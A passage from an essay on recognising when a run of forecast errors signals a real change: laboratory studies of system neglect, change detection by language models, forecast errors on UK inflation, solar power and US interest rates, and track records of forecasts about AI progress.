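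Exponential smoothing gives the newest errors the most weight and older errors progressively less. The analyst keeps a running correction and, after each error of the original model, moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards that error. With a fraction of 0.2 and a start at zero, the eight errors bring the correction to 0.82. If the model is sound, smoothing raises the average squared error by 11 percent. If the model is off by one standard deviation, smoothing reduces the average squared error from 2 to 1.11 once the correction has caught up. If we ignore the time it takes to catch up, smoothing therefore lowers the average squared error overall when the model is off by one standard deviation more than about a ninth of the time.

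Eklund, Kapetanios and Price compared several such methods for the Bank of England. In their theory, exponential smoothing ranks first when the average level shifts repeatedly at random, followed by a model fitted only to a recent window of data, and then by an average of forecasts from windows of different lengths. They found no clear ranking for a single shift at a fixed date. In their simulations, averaging across windows often improved the forecasts and did little harm when changes were small or rare. They found similar results for many British and American economic series.

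None of these corrections fully fixes a change in slope. If the outcomes rise a further 0.2 standard deviations above the forecasts each period, the average of the last eight errors is 4.5 periods out of date, so the corrected forecasts remain too low by 0.9 standard deviations. The analyst would need to correct the slope as well, which is harder to estimate from a few errors.

Successful corrections also remove the evidence of a change, because the errors of the corrected forecasts centre on zero again. A forecaster can keep that evidence by publishing the corrected forecasts while still recording the original model's errors.

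## Laboratory experiments on how people detect a change

Many forecasters who notice a run of errors judge by intuition whether the world has changed. Psychologists can test how good such judgments are in a laboratory, because there they choose the process that generates the data and can work out the right answer.

### Red urns and blue urns

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, ran three such experiments. Every sequence started with draws from a "red" urn, which held mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a "blue" urn with the proportions reversed. Participants saw only the colours of the balls, but they knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch. This is enough to calculate the probability that the switch has happened, using the same formula as Shiryaev's rule.

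In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls. The chance of a switch before each draw was 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent, and the urns were mixed 60:40, 75:25 or 90:10, in 12 combinations. After every ball, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened. After each sequence, they learned whether and when it had. More accurate answers earned more money. Participants earned $11.62 on average, while someone who calculated correctly would have earned $14.23.

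Massey and Wu expected people to make a mistake they call system neglect, in which they pay attention to the signal (the colours of the balls) but not enough to the system that produces it (the chance of a switch and the mix of balls in the urns). They predicted that people would therefore overreact when changes are rare and signals are noisy, and underreact when changes are common and signals are clear.

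To measure this, Massey and Wu estimated the chances of a switch and the weight for each ball that would best reproduce the participants' median answers. People treated a 2 percent chance of a switch as about 3.4 percent and a 20 percent chance as about 10 percent, so a tenfold difference shrank to a threefold one. A blue ball should multiply the odds of a switch by 1.5 with 60:40 urns and by 9 with 90:10 urns, but people answered as if these factors were about 2.1 and 5.5.

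Suppose the chance of a switch is 2 percent, the urns are mixed 60:40 and the first ball is blue. The correct odds of a switch are 0.02/0.98 times 1.5, which is 0.031, or a probability of 3 percent. With the fitted values, the odds are 0.034/0.966 times 2.1, which gives a probability of 7 percent. The table continues this sequence, then repeats the calculations for a 20 percent chance of a switch and 90:10 urns.

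| Sequence | Ball | Correct probability of a switch | With the fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare switch, noisy signal | Blue | 3% | 7% |
| | Blue | 7% | 18% |
| | Red | 6% | 12% |
| | Blue | 12% | 26% |
| | Blue | 19% | 45% |
| Common switch, clear signal | Red | 3% | 2% |
| | Red | 3% | 2% |
| | Blue | 72% | 43% |
| | Blue | 97% | 84% |

With the 60:40 urns, a switch is still unlikely after four blue balls out of five, even though they look like strong evidence. With the 90:10 urns, one blue ball should be enough to make a switch more likely than not.

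The raw answers from this experiment are less clear than the fitted values. After a blue ball, participants raised their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 combinations. The median rise was 2 percentage points instead of 6 in the most stable and noisy combination, and 12 instead of 23 in the most unstable and clear one. The shortfall in points is larger in the unstable case, as system neglect predicts. But the proportional shortfall is larger in the stable case, where people made only about 40 percent of the correct move, compared with about half in the unstable case.

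The second experiment gives better evidence because it was designed to rule out carelessness as the explanation. Someone who should say 97 percent has much more room to err downwards than upwards, so Massey and Wu gave 32 students sequences of six balls for which the correct final answer was always around 40, 50 or 60 percent. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones, with 60:40 urns and a 5 percent chance of a switch, give 41 percent. So do red, red, blue, red, blue, red with 80:20 urns and a 15 percent chance. Carelessness alone should have produced about the same average answers, but people tended to give higher ones when the sequence of colours was striking and the system made a switch unlikely. Of 27 comparisons between combinations of sequence and system, 23 came out as predicted.

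### Predicting the next ball

In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, for 9 cents per correct prediction. They were right 64 percent of the time, while correct calculation would have made them right 69 percent of the time. They also changed their predictions 42 percent more often than they should have. So with the same kind of sequence, people reacted too little when they stated probabilities and too much when they made choices. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a probability start from their last answer and adjust it too little, whereas people choosing between two colours can only keep their answer or switch.

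A participant should predict blue as soon as a switch is more likely than not. With the rarest switches and noisiest urns, people first predicted blue when the correct probability of a switch averaged 11 percent. With the most common switches and clearest urns, that probability averaged 90 percent.

These two figures make the mistake look bigger than it is. In the clear case, a single blue ball raises the probability from about 3 percent to about 70, so even a perfect participant would never switch at exactly 50. In the noisy case, blue becomes the right prediction only if a sequence begins with seven blue balls, so nearly anyone who predicts blue at all does so too early. The direction of the difference is still consistent with system neglect, as are the values Massey and Wu estimated from all the predictions.

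Their explanation draws on earlier work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Suppose a coin is biased to land on one side 70 percent of the time, and we want to know which side. Getting 32 heads in 60 tosses is better evidence that the coin favors heads than getting four in five. The likelihood ratio depends on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is 4 in the long series and 3 in the short one, so the ratios are (7/3)⁴, or about 30, and (7/3)³, or about 13. Yet the short series seems more convincing, because people notice the proportion of heads (the strength) and give too little thought to the number of tosses (the weight). In the same way, they notice a run of blue balls and give too little thought to how often such runs occur by chance.

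Practice helped only a little. In the first experiment, system neglect was most pronounced in the first few sequences, then stayed about the same.

### Experiments with forecasts

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found the same pattern when people forecast the demand for a product. Each period brought a temporary shock, which affected only that period's demand, and in some series also a permanent shock, which moved the level for good. The best method is exponential smoothing. If W is the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the temporary ones, the best fraction of each error to add to the forecast is

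2/(1 + √(1 + 4/W))

With no permanent shocks, the best fraction is zero, because every error is noise. If the permanent shocks are four times as large as the temporary ones, W is 16 and the fraction is 0.94.

*Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes a replication of these two conditions with 274 students at two American universities. The original experiment had 43 people in each condition.

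| Series | Best fraction | Original | Texas at Dallas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permanent shocks | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Large permanent shocks | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The mistakes were a little smaller the second time, but all were in the same direction and statistically clear. This is strong evidence for the basic pattern because the team fixed its sample size and analysis in advance.

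Overreaction reduced accuracy more than underreaction did. Simple smoothing with a fraction of 0.39 raises the average squared error in a stable series by about 24 percent. In the unstable series, using 0.70 instead of 0.94 raises it by only about 7 percent. Kremer and colleagues also found that people lost more accuracy in stable series than in unstable ones.

*A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) reprints a 2010 experiment in which thirty people predicted the next number in long series of numbers between 0 and 300. The numbers scattered around an average that jumped about once every 25 draws. Participants knew that the numbers were noisy and that the process would change, but they had to work out for themselves how noisy the numbers were and how often the process changed.

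A good forecaster in this task should give a new number much more weight when it misses the forecast by a lot. Suppose nine numbers have come from the same average, with a standard deviation of 15. If the tenth misses the forecast by 30, the miss is probably noise, and the number should get a weight of about 0.13. The right weight is about 0.32 for a miss of 45. A miss of 60 almost certainly means that the average has jumped, so the weight should be about 0.89.

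Participants reacted more to errors that were large compared with the noise, but not by enough. Their average weights ranged from 0.07 to 0.71. When Nassar and colleagues fitted a model to each person's forecasts, most people seemed to expect changes far more often than the true rate of 4 percent, yet they reacted too weakly when the average jumped. People who seemed to expect many changes did better just after a jump, but worse in quiet periods, than people who seemed to expect few.

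Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In a version of the task, they also gave a range that should contain the next number 85 percent of the time. Those who reacted most to new numbers gave the narrowest ranges, probably because people who attribute most errors to changes underestimate the noise.

*Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* also suggests that people expect too much change, since they tend to assume by default that their environment changes abruptly, even when it is stable. The method people use may be fairly simple, though. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, matched human performance with a mixture of a few smoothing rules that react at different speeds.

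### Two kinds of neglect in the brain

Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the urn task with 30 people while scanning their brains. George Wu also worked on the original study. Participants treated a switch rate of 1 percent as if it were 3.7 percent and one of 10 percent as if it were 6.5 percent, so they treated a tenfold difference as less than twofold.

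For the eight positive errors from the earlier sections, Shiryaev's rule gives a 57 percent probability of a shift of one standard deviation if the prior rate is 1 in 100, and 96 percent if it is 1 in 10. Someone who distorted the rates like these participants, but weighed the errors correctly, would say 85 and 93 percent, so their answer would hardly depend on how often the world changes.

People who neglected the switch rate most were not especially likely to neglect the noise too. The brain scans are consistent with this. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, was related to people's sensitivity to the switch rate. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas was related to their sensitivity to the noise, but only when a ball pointed towards a switch. These are correlations in 30 people, so the behaviour is better evidence than the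 scans. Another 30 people, in a control group where the urn never switched during a sequence, misjudged the noise in much the same way, so that part of system neglect is a general problem with weighing evidence.

### Language models

Language models do well when the signals are clear. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested several models on a card-sorting task. The player must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice after enough correct matches. All the models except DeepSeek's clearly outperformed the human participants and came close to the best possible strategy. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), people and models that had grasped the structure of a task reversed all their answers after a single error, including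 answers for items they had not yet seen in the new situation. The others relearned the answers gradually.

In tasks like these, one unexpected "incorrect" is close to proof of a change. Forecasters rarely get such clear feedback, and when outcomes are noisy, reacting quickly can be a mistake. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people and models repeatedly chose between two options, one of which occasionally produced a large loss. After a surprising loss, people became more likely to switch options, even if that meant switching to the one that had just lost. The models didn't do this and mostly chose whichever option had done best in the latest round, which is also a poor way to deal with noise.

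*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes a similar tendency as a Bayesian calculation that gradually discounts old evidence. Like exponential smoothing, this loses some accuracy when nothing changes. This limit doesn't seem inherent to the technology. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026), transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, matched the theoretically best methods after being trained on sequences with change-points.

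Results so far are discouraging for the use of language models in place of people in such experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model of human behaviour, on a choice between two options whose rewards swapped after 50 rounds. After the swap, Centaur shifted only weakly to the better option on average, and in some runs it didn't shift at all.

### From students to expert forecasters

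Expert forecasters have a harder problem than Massey and Wu's participants, because nobody tells them how often their field changes, how noisy it is, or how large a change would be. The participants neglected numbers shown on the screen, which is a different failing from not having them. Massey and Wu say that their experiments don't show how people estimate such numbers.

Nassar's experiment is closer to the experts' situation, and its participants reacted too much to noise and too little to real jumps. But they saw 200 numbers in each series, with about eight jumps. A forecaster with one error per quarter would need 50 years to collect 200 errors, and might never find out whether an apparent change was real.

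I expect the direction of the mistake to carry over from the laboratory to real forecasting better than its size. People forecasting a noisy series that rarely changes will probably see too many turning points, and people in a fast-moving field with good data will probably see them too late. The slow updating by people who forecast AI progress would fit the second case, although it could have other causes.

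One such cause is that experts have more at stake than a few cents per answer. Changing course is often expensive, and people with an interest in the old situation may be reluctant to see that it has ended. Massey and Wu mention the American bicycle maker Schwinn, whose managers dismissed the mountain bike as a fad in the late 1970s. The company lost its dominance of the market and eventually went bankrupt. In a case like this, we can't tell whether the managers misjudged the evidence or didn't want to believe it.

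Writing down the rate of change and the usual noise before looking at the errors is sensible but probably won't be enough to prevent system neglect. Massey and Wu's participants could see both numbers throughout every sequence and still gave them too little weight. A forecaster who has estimates of both should put them into the formula and compare the result with their intuition.

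## Records of forecasts that erred one way for years

Researchers know when the world changed in a laboratory experiment, but nobody knows for certain with real forecasts, even years later. Long records and the forecasters' own explanations help. Central banks underestimated inflation in 2021 and 2022, the International Energy Agency underestimated solar power for well over a decade, and forecasters repeatedly overestimated interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis. These errors look alike but had different causes.

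### Inflation in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4 percent at the end of that year and return to the 2 percent target by the end of 2023. Inflation averaged 10.8 percent in the last quarter of 2022, which was 8.2 percentage points above the forecast. (CPIH, a broader index that includes homeowners' housing costs, rose by a little over 9 percent.)

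The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of this error to energy. Wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600 percent. The August forecast took its gas prices from the futures market, and its price for the third quarter of 2022 was 77 percent below the actual price. Export prices in other countries explain nearly 1 more point under the Bank's usual assumptions. They may explain another 2 points, because firms seem to have passed on costs faster and more fully than usual.

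A single jump in prices raises year-on-year inflation for four quarters, so it can cause about four positive errors in a row without any lasting change. Correlated errors are therefore the best explanation for the first part of the run. But the run lasted too long to result from one jump. For forecasts made since August 2021, inflation two years later was on average nearly 2 points higher than forecast, and energy explains little of this. Energy prices fell faster than the forecasts made from November 2021 to August 2022 had assumed.

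Bank staff think that wages rising to catch up with prices explain much of the later error. In one of their models, this effect is nearly 1 point in late 2023. They also think workers and firms may now set wages and prices differently, which would be a regime change. The evidence for this is limited because the period contains only 13 one-year forecast errors and five three-year ones.

The Bank's other forecasts had different problems. The table shows one-year forecasts, in percentage points.

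| | Typical error, 2015–19 | Typical error, 2022–25 | Average error, 2015–19 | Average error, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Wage growth | 0.9 | 3.1 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| Unemployment | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The unemployment forecasts were too high in both periods, and an internal evaluation had found the same pattern in 2015, so the model seems to have been biased all along. The wage forecasts went from too high to too low, which is harder to explain without some change in the world.

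A CUSUM on the one-year inflation forecasts would have given an alarm fairly early, around December 2021, when the Bank first raised interest rates. With the usual spread of 0.6 points and the common settings (k = 0.5 and h = 4), a single error above 2.7 points is enough to trigger it. In late 2020 the Bank forecast inflation of about 2 percent a year ahead, and it reached about 5 percent in the last quarter of 2021. Russia hadn't yet invaded Ukraine, so no rule could have predicted the full rise from the errors up to then.

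The Bank of England repeatedly raised its inflation forecasts, but they kept returning to the target. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that slow reactions contributed to the errors, as well as unpredictable shocks. They use large and growing one-quarter errors of the same sign to estimate how the trend has bent. Their column, *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation* (2025), recommends replacing intercept corrections with these bent trends. This makes sense when errors are growing, because an average of past errors is then always out of date.

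The Bank's main defence is that other forecasters did no better. Over 2015–25, two statistical models forecasting one year ahead would have had typical errors 10 to 20 percent larger than the Bank's, and the average outside forecaster was about as accurate as the Bank. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks. This is good evidence that the errors weren't due to a mistake peculiar to the Bank. But the Bank didn't compare its forecasts with a method designed to adapt quickly to changes in trend, so the comparison doesn't show whether it could have reacted faster.

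How far back the data go also matters. The Bank's comparison models use data from 1987 or 1997 onwards, which leaves out the oil crises of the 1970s. David Hendry and John Muellbauer, in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, describe a model based on a century and a half of data that captured the 2022 surge in inflation well. Against that longer record, 2022 looks more like the return of an old regime than the start of a new one. The model then overpredicted inflation in 2023, partly because it assumed that wages would make up for 80 percent of the previous year's inflation, when they made up for only 60 percent.

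Treating a shock as lasting can also be a mistake. In August 2022 the Bank's central forecast assumed that energy prices would stay near their peak. It switched to market prices in November, and energy prices then fell even faster than those prices implied. Both forecasts showed a long fall in GDP that never happened.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In the 2010 edition's central scenario, the world would reach roughly 180 gigawatts of solar capacity by the mid-2020s. The world passed that level around the beginning of 2015 and had about 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024.

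Later editions started from the new, higher level but made much the same mistake, typically projecting that yearly installations would stay roughly flat or even fall. Actual installations grew by nearly 30 percent a year on average, from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 50 in 2015 and over 400 in 2023.

The errors grew every few years when measured in gigawatts, as if the trend kept bending upwards, but they were much steadier in proportion to actual installations. If installations grow by 30 percent a year, a forecast of no growth is always too low by a factor of about 1.3 after one year and 3.7 after five. Solar power was already growing exponentially when the forecasts began, so the best explanation is that the scenarios were biased from the start, and no change-point is needed to explain the errors.

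A monitoring rule would have taken several years to give an alarm, because yearly growth varied from almost nothing to more than 70 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the average one-year error would have been a little over one standard deviation, so CUSUM would have needed about six yearly errors. Five-year forecasts would have missed by about three standard deviations, so two errors would have been enough, but the first would have arrived after five years and the second after about six.

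The IEA usually answers that its scenarios show what would happen under existing or announced policies, and aren't forecasts. Governments kept adding more support for solar power. The IEA's description of its method is fair, and the Bank's forecasts are conditional too. But if governments add policies every few years, a scenario without new ones will be too low every time. A reader who wants a forecast should then correct the scenario for past errors.

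### Interest rates after 2008

The US Federal Reserve held its main interest rate close to zero from the end of 2008 until the end of 2015. Forecasters and the policymakers who set the rate often expected it to rise sooner and faster than it did. In September 2014 the median Federal Reserve policymaker projected a rate of about 2.9 percent at the end of 2016, but the actual rate was about 0.6 percent.

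*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) examines professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US government debt from 1981 to 2019. The forecasts were too high by an average of 0.18 percentage points one quarter ahead and 0.70 percentage points four quarters ahead. When rates fell in 1985–87, 1991–93 and 2001–03, forecasters repeatedly expected a rise that didn't come. This record suggests that the bias predates the 2008 crisis.

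This bias was hard to notice at the time. The 0.70-point bias has a standard error of 0.19 over 154 quarters. With errors this noisy and correlated, it takes about 45 quarters, or 11 years, for an average of −0.70 to be two standard errors from zero. Compared with a baseline from the early 1980s, when rates swung widely, the errors after 2008 would also have looked ordinary.

Policymakers gradually lowered their estimate of the normal long-run level of the Federal Reserve's rate, from about 4.25 percent in 2012 to about 2.5 percent by 2019. Professional forecasters also had information that past rates couldn't give them, because from 2012 to 2015 the Federal Reserve said explicitly that it would keep the rate near zero for several years. Farmer and colleagues' model learns only from past rates, so it doesn't capture how these statements affected the forecasts.

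### Learning too slowly without being irrational

Economists have often taken one-sided errors as a sign that forecasters waste information. Farmer and colleagues point out that this inference assumes the forecasters already know how the economy works. A forecaster who has to learn how it works from the data can use all the data correctly and still err in one direction for decades.

In their model, the interest rate is the sum of a long-run level, whose changes are permanent, and a temporary deviation from it. A fraction ρ of the deviation carries over from each quarter to the next. The forecaster doesn't know ρ or how much of the rate's movement is permanent, and uses Bayes' rule to learn both.

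Suppose the rate is 2 points below its long-run level. A forecaster who believes that ρ is 0.76 expects the gap to shrink to 2 × 0.76⁴, or 0.67 points, within a year. If ρ is really 0.95, the gap will still be about 1.63 points. The forecast will be too high by nearly a point, and later forecasts will also be too high for as long as the rate stays low.

The forecaster learns slowly because quarterly movements contain little information about the long run. A lasting fall in rates could mean that temporary deviations last longer than expected or that the long-run level has moved. In simulations, Farmer and colleagues gave forecasters initial beliefs centred on a persistence (ρ) of 0.4 when the true value was 0.95. After almost 70 years of learning, the forecasters' estimates were still well below 0.95. The correlated errors disappeared when the initial beliefs were centred on the true value,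 and the pattern reversed when forecasters expected too much persistence.

Run on real data with beliefs starting in 1951, the model overpredicts the rate four quarters ahead by an average of 0.51 points, not far from the real forecasters' 0.70. It also reproduces most of the correlation between successive errors. However, Farmer and colleagues chose the initial beliefs that best matched the real forecasters' errors, so the result shows only that rational learning could have caused them.

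The beliefs they found are at least plausible. These beliefs imply that most movements in interest rates are temporary, which was reasonable to think in 1951 because the yield on long-term British government bonds had not risen above 6 percent since 1727, even during the Napoleonic Wars. US short-term rates then climbed to about 15 percent in the early 1980s and fell almost to zero over the next three decades, a rise and fall without precedent.

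Correcting the forecasts by their average past error would have been risky. The model's estimate of the long-run rate was too low in the 1960s and 1970s and too high after the early 1980s, so a correction based on the first period would have made the forecasts worse in the second.

The same study looks at US government forecasts of GDP growth, which were too low in the late 1990s and too high after the 2008 crisis. Over the whole record, the average error ranges from +0.27 points one year ahead to −0.62 points four years ahead, and none of the averages is statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone who saw only one of these runs would probably have called the forecasts biased, but the full record, with long runs in both directions, looks more like autocorrelation.

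### Slow uptake of information

In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) give another explanation, which is that forecasts are slow to reflect news. Some forecasters may not update every quarter, or they may see only noisy signals and react cautiously. In both cases the average forecast moves only part of the way towards the right answer.

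For example, suppose news should raise an inflation forecast from 2 to 4 percent, but only half of the forecasters update each quarter. The average forecast rises to 3 percent, then 3.5, then 3.75. If inflation is 4 percent, the errors are +1, +0.5 and +0.25. Each error equals the latest revision of the forecast. More generally, if a fraction λ of forecasters doesn't update, then on average

error = λ/(1 − λ) × revision

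Economists can estimate how slowly information spreads by comparing forecast errors with forecast revisions. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that the two were positively related in forecasts from the United States and other countries. For the interest-rate forecasts made three quarters ahead, Farmer and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.62, which would mean that 38 percent of forecasters don't update in a given quarter.

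Farmer and colleagues doubt this explanation for professionals, who follow the news daily and can see interest rates exactly. It also can't explain the slope of −1.63 for US GDP forecasts four years ahead. A negative slope means that forecasters revised too much, and no value of λ between 0 and 1 produces a negative slope. In Farmer and colleagues' learning model, the slope can be positive or negative.

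More recent work suggests the relation may not be stable. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* summarises work by Frydman and Tabor (2025) that split US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021 into three periods. For 1970–79 the slope was 1.117, which would mean that 53 percent of forecasters don't update in a given quarter. For 1980–2019 it was 0.072, or 7 percent. It was clearly positive again in 2020–21, but that period has only eight observations.

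The slopes for the first two periods differ by 1.045, but the estimate for the 1970s has a standard error of 0.595, so the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero (p of about 0.09). Frydman and Tabor also used an algorithm to search for breaks at any date and found several. By that estimate, the slope was significantly positive only from early 1972 to early 1974, although the exact dates depend on the search method. It is therefore risky to treat slow uptake as a permanent feature of inflation forecasts.

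They attribute the shifts to changes that nobody could have foreseen, even as probabilities. Their summary also describes a paper by Ina Hajdini and André Kurmann, which finds that even rational forecasters with full information will make errors that look biased if inflation switches between regimes they know about.

Suppose inflation is normally 2 percent but has a 10 percent chance each year of being 8 percent. The best forecast is 2.6 percent. Over ten years with one high year, this forecast is 0.6 points too high nine times and 5.4 points too low once, so the errors add up to zero. But if the high year comes last, an analyst who looks at the first nine years will find that the forecast was too high in every one. Correcting for that error would lower the forecast to 2 percent and remove its allowance for high inflation. The Bank of England similarly warns that a few exceptionally large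 shocks in one direction can make its own sound forecasts look biased afterwards.

### Famous failures and hindsight

People remember forecasts that failed badly. In July 2023 the Bank of England announced that Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, would review its forecasting, and the review came out in April 2024. The inflation forecasts of 2015–19, which were off by an average of 0.1 points, would not have prompted a review.

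Choosing famous cases makes lasting changes look more common than they are. Sound models also produce long runs of errors in one direction by chance, and most of these runs end without anyone writing about them. We would need to count those too to estimate how often such a run means that the world has changed. We can learn from three famous cases which causes are possible, but not how common each one is.

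It's also much easier to see a turning point afterwards. Farmer and colleagues used the same model to estimate the long-run interest rate twice, first with only the data available at each date and then with all the data up to 2019. The first estimate was below the second until the early 1980s, then above it until almost the end of the record. The forecasters in the model missed the change because the data needed to see it hadn't arrived yet.

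Proposed improvements have the same problem when their designers already know what happened. Hendry and Muellbauer report that a more adaptable model would have cut the typical error in UK productivity forecasts by 75 percent in the decade after early 2010. They add that it would have failed badly in 2020, because it assumes no further breaks. A central bank most needs help immediately after a shift, but Castle says in INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods* that the team's inflation forecasts are very accurate "other than immediately after each unmodelled shift".

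Even the Bank's August 2021 forecast looks better or worse depending on when one judges it. It seemed absurd at the end of 2022. By mid-2024 inflation had returned close to the predicted path, although prices were much higher than the forecast implied. If inflation had stayed at 8 percent, the change-point in 2021 would now seem obvious.

Analysts can reduce this problem by testing a rule only on data that were available at the time. The Bank has published data and code that make this possible for its own forecasts. Anyone who uses them to choose a monitoring rule will still know what happened in 2022, so only later errors can test the rule fairly.

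## Records of forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress have only a few years of results to learn from, while central banks can compare a run of errors with decades of earlier ones. Most of the AI forecasts were too low, some by a lot, but a few well-known ones were too high.

### The tournaments of 2021 and 2022

From 2021 to 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The forecasters included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events. Both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In the second year the machine learning researchers did better, but the superforecasters still predicted scores that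 were too low.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
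| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same improvements in AI models raise all four scores. If the results are very closely linked, the probability could be as high as 2.3 percent, which is the probability the superforecasters gave to the least likely result. For the experts, the two figures are 1 in 500 and 8.6 percent. How badly the forecasters did depends heavily on how closely the results are linked.

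These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, so their larger errors on AI don't mean they were worse forecasters overall.

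### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025 the institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent just after the survey closed.

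A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent means five solved. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more about one time in 20, and the best of several such models would reach five more often. This miss alone is therefore weaker evidence than "five years early" suggests.

Another LEAP question was about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also publishes a stricter version for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. When LEAP asked about the stricter version on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters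 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The median expert predicted a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. That is almost exactly what METR's old estimate of the trend implied, whether or not the experts calculated it that way. *METR Time Horizons* gives both that estimate and a more recent pace of about tenfold a year, at which 1.5 hours would have become about 7.5 by December.

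Of the panel's experts and superforecasters, 264 rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. The superforecasters in this group raised their ratings about twice as much as the experts did. The superforecasters, who used to be the more cautious group, now expect models to handle eight-hour tasks at 80 percent success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

### Forecasts for 2025

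At the end of 2024, the survey organisation AI Digest asked people for forecasts about 2025. The 421 participants came mainly through social media and a newsletter. They were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
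|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn |
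| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | −1.4 |

Five of the seven errors are positive. Seven fair coins give at least five heads about 23 percent of the time, so the signs are no evidence of bias. Participants' 80 percent ranges were also reasonable. For four of the five benchmarks, between 76 and 87 percent of the ranges contained the outcome, compared with 70 percent for Cybench and 58 percent for revenue.

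Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the forecasting error on Cybench. Some participants thought the tasks looked hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because those would draw attention to their models' hacking abilities. The second error was about what companies would publish rather than how fast AI would progress.

The OSWorld result is hard to interpret because a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks. The FrontierMath forecast also mixes measurements from two sources. Participants started from OpenAI's figure of about 25 percent for its model o3, but Epoch AI later measured 18.7 percent and used its own tests to determine the outcome. The very small error on FrontierMath may therefore be partly luck.

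### Cotra and Todd grade themselves

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, she forecast what it would be at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, and she gave a 60 percent chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours.

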